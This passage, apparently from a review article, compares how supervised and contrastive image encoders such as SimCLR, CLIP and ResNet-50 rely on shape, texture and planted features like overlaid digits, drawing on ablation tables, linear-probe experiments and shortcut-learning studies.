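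They propose removing one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. Smoothing the image while preserving strong edges suppresses texture. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts the shape of parts. The table shows the accuracy that people and three supervised networks kept on 800 ImageNet photographs, as a percentage of their original accuracy.

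| | Texture suppressed | Overall shape disrupted | Shape of parts disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | – | – | 65 |
| People | – | – | 76 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the researchers shuffled small pieces of each image than when they removed texture. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle also creates many artificial edges, which could themselves confuse a network, so the 28% figure may exaggerate this reliance. But the high accuracy without texture would be hard to explain if the network recognized objects by texture alone.

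A network can prefer texture and still classify images accurately without it. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points to the class that the texture indicates and 2 points to the class that the shape indicates. When the two conflict, it always chooses the texture's class, so its shape bias is 0%. On ordinary images, removing the texture changes no answers, because the shape still indicates the right class. Images with conflicting features therefore show which feature dominates when they disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each, a distinction that *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also makes.

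The test is also a poor measure of what information the encoder has kept. Hermann and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on a late layer of a frozen supervised ResNet-50, using the repainted images. The classifiers identified the texture with 80.9% accuracy and the shape with 66.2%, where guessing would give about 6%. The layer therefore still contained shape information that the network had mostly not used in its own answers.

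Later studies of systems that combine an image encoder with a language model confirm that the same representation can lead to different preferences. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 60% for a large CLIP vision transformer and 22% for a supervised ResNet-50. Most of the combined systems tested scored higher than CLIP, although many used it as their encoder. Changing only the wording of the question moved one system's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. CLIP and the ResNet-50 also differ in architecture and training images, so captions may not explain the gap between them.

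### Planting competing features

Researchers have more control if they put two features into the training images and then check which one the encoder learns. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) overlaid a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph, repeating it in nine fixed places so that random crops would often include it. They varied how many different digit images they used. After training SimCLR on the combined images, they fitted one linear probe to recognize the digits and another to recognize the ImageNet classes.

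As the number of distinct digit images increased, SimCLR's accuracy rose on the digit probe and fell on the ImageNet probe. This follows from the loss function, which trains the encoder to match two views of the same image. In a batch of 1,024 photographs with only ten distinct digit images, about 100 photographs share each digit image, so the encoder has to use the photograph to match the views. With many thousands of digit images, the digit alone is almost enough, and the encoder can match views without learning much about the photograph. The number of digit images had little effect on the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 supervised with ImageNet labels.

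The second experiment gives a more direct comparison. Chen, Luo and Li placed two digits on a blank canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. They trained ResNet-18s, some with SimCLR and others with labels, using the same random cropping, then tested linear probes on one digit at a time. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. The SimCLR results use a temperature of 0.05, the better of the two settings for the small digit.

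| Width of the larger digit | Supervised, small digit | SimCLR, small digit | Supervised, large digit | SimCLR, large digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 99.6 | 98.2 |

When the large digit is at its widest, the supervised and contrastive encoders differ by only 1.4 points on that digit but by 59 points on the small one, so testing only the large digit would have made them look almost equally good. When the large digit was 60 pixels wide, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit at a temperature of 0.2 had already dropped to 24.9%, not far above the 16.6% of an untrained network.

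SimCLR can learn useful features from images with several objects. When Chen, Luo and Li trained it on images with up to eight digits of the same size, a probe recognized single digits with about 99% accuracy, similar to supervised training. The small digit's disadvantage came from competing with a larger one, which is more likely to be visible in both crops.

A third experiment added channels to the images, alongside red, green and blue. These held a random number that was the same in both views of an image but usually differed between images. Ten binary channels give 1,024 combinations, enough to tell apart most images in a batch of 1,024. On small photographs, fewer than 15 such bits made the encoder ignore the visible image completely. A larger batch helps little, because each extra bit doubles the number of images that the encoder can tell apart from the added channels alone. The channels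 did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing images, so self-supervised training in general is not the cause.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that the contrastive loss permits this behaviour. The paper calls a feature suppressed if changing it does not change the distribution of the encoder's outputs. In an idealized setting with independent, evenly distributed features and unlimited negatives, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses a given feature or distinguishes all its values. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the encoder has learned any particular feature.

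One study tested SimCLR on artificial images that each combined one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Across 33 encoders with different settings, a lower loss went with better recognition of colour but worse recognition of shape and texture. On photographs overlaid with digits, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects. The trade-off also depended on the temperature setting. At a high temperature, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the negatives that most resemble the anchor, improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

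*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports a similar pattern for SimCLR and MoCo v2. Linear probes did well on overlaid digits and less well on the objects underneath. On the artificial images, they did well on colour and texture but badly on shape.

Labels do not necessarily protect an encoder from shortcuts. In Chen, Luo and Li's photograph experiment, learning the overlaid digit did not help the supervised networks predict the labels. Those networks may have suppressed the digit, but the published results for them cover only the ImageNet classes. When the digit did predict the label, as in the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a supervised network relied on it and ignored the clothing. In both kinds of training, the encoder tends to learn an easy feature that lowers the loss, and the training task determines which features lower it.

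### Whether the behavioural tests contradict the explanation studies

The 2020 comparison found that self-supervised and supervised encoders behaved similarly, while Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP's truck classifier responded to a logo and the supervised encoder's did not. These findings are compatible because CLIP was not among the eight contrastive encoders in the 2020 study, and SimCLR, which was, did not respond to the logo either. The 2021 follow-up did test CLIP, and found that its errors on sketches resembled people's more closely than most networks' errors did.

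Networks with high error consistency could still differ by as much as the logo's effect, which lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 4.5 points. The supervised networks in *Beyond accuracy* averaged 54% accuracy on silhouettes. At that accuracy, even a κ of 0.67 means that only one of two networks is right on about 16% of the images. The behavioural tests also contained no pasted logos, so they could not have detected this difference. Two encoders can both prefer texture to shape and still respond differently to printed words.

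The results with planted digits fit Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation that SimCLR ignored the logo because a mark in one corner rarely appears in both crops. Digits planted in nine places often appear in both, and SimCLR learned them but learned less about the photograph. Whether the encoder ignores a printed mark or relies on it may therefore depend on where the mark appears. Training SimCLR on trucks with the logo in the corner, in the centre and in nine places would test this.

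The heatmaps of anglers and fish are harder to reconcile with the behavioural results, but error consistency cannot show whether the heatmaps were misleading. A classifier that uses the angler and one that uses the fish would differ in their errors only on images where one of the two cues suggests the wrong species.

The age of the models limits the evidence for similarity. All eight contrastive encoders date from 2020 or earlier, use a convolutional network and learned from ImageNet by matching views of an image. Park and colleagues later tested vision transformers and found that even two self-supervised methods differed, as MoCo v3 depended more on shape and SimMIM more on texture. The results for SimCLR and the first MoCo therefore cannot be assumed to apply to newer encoders such as DINOv3.
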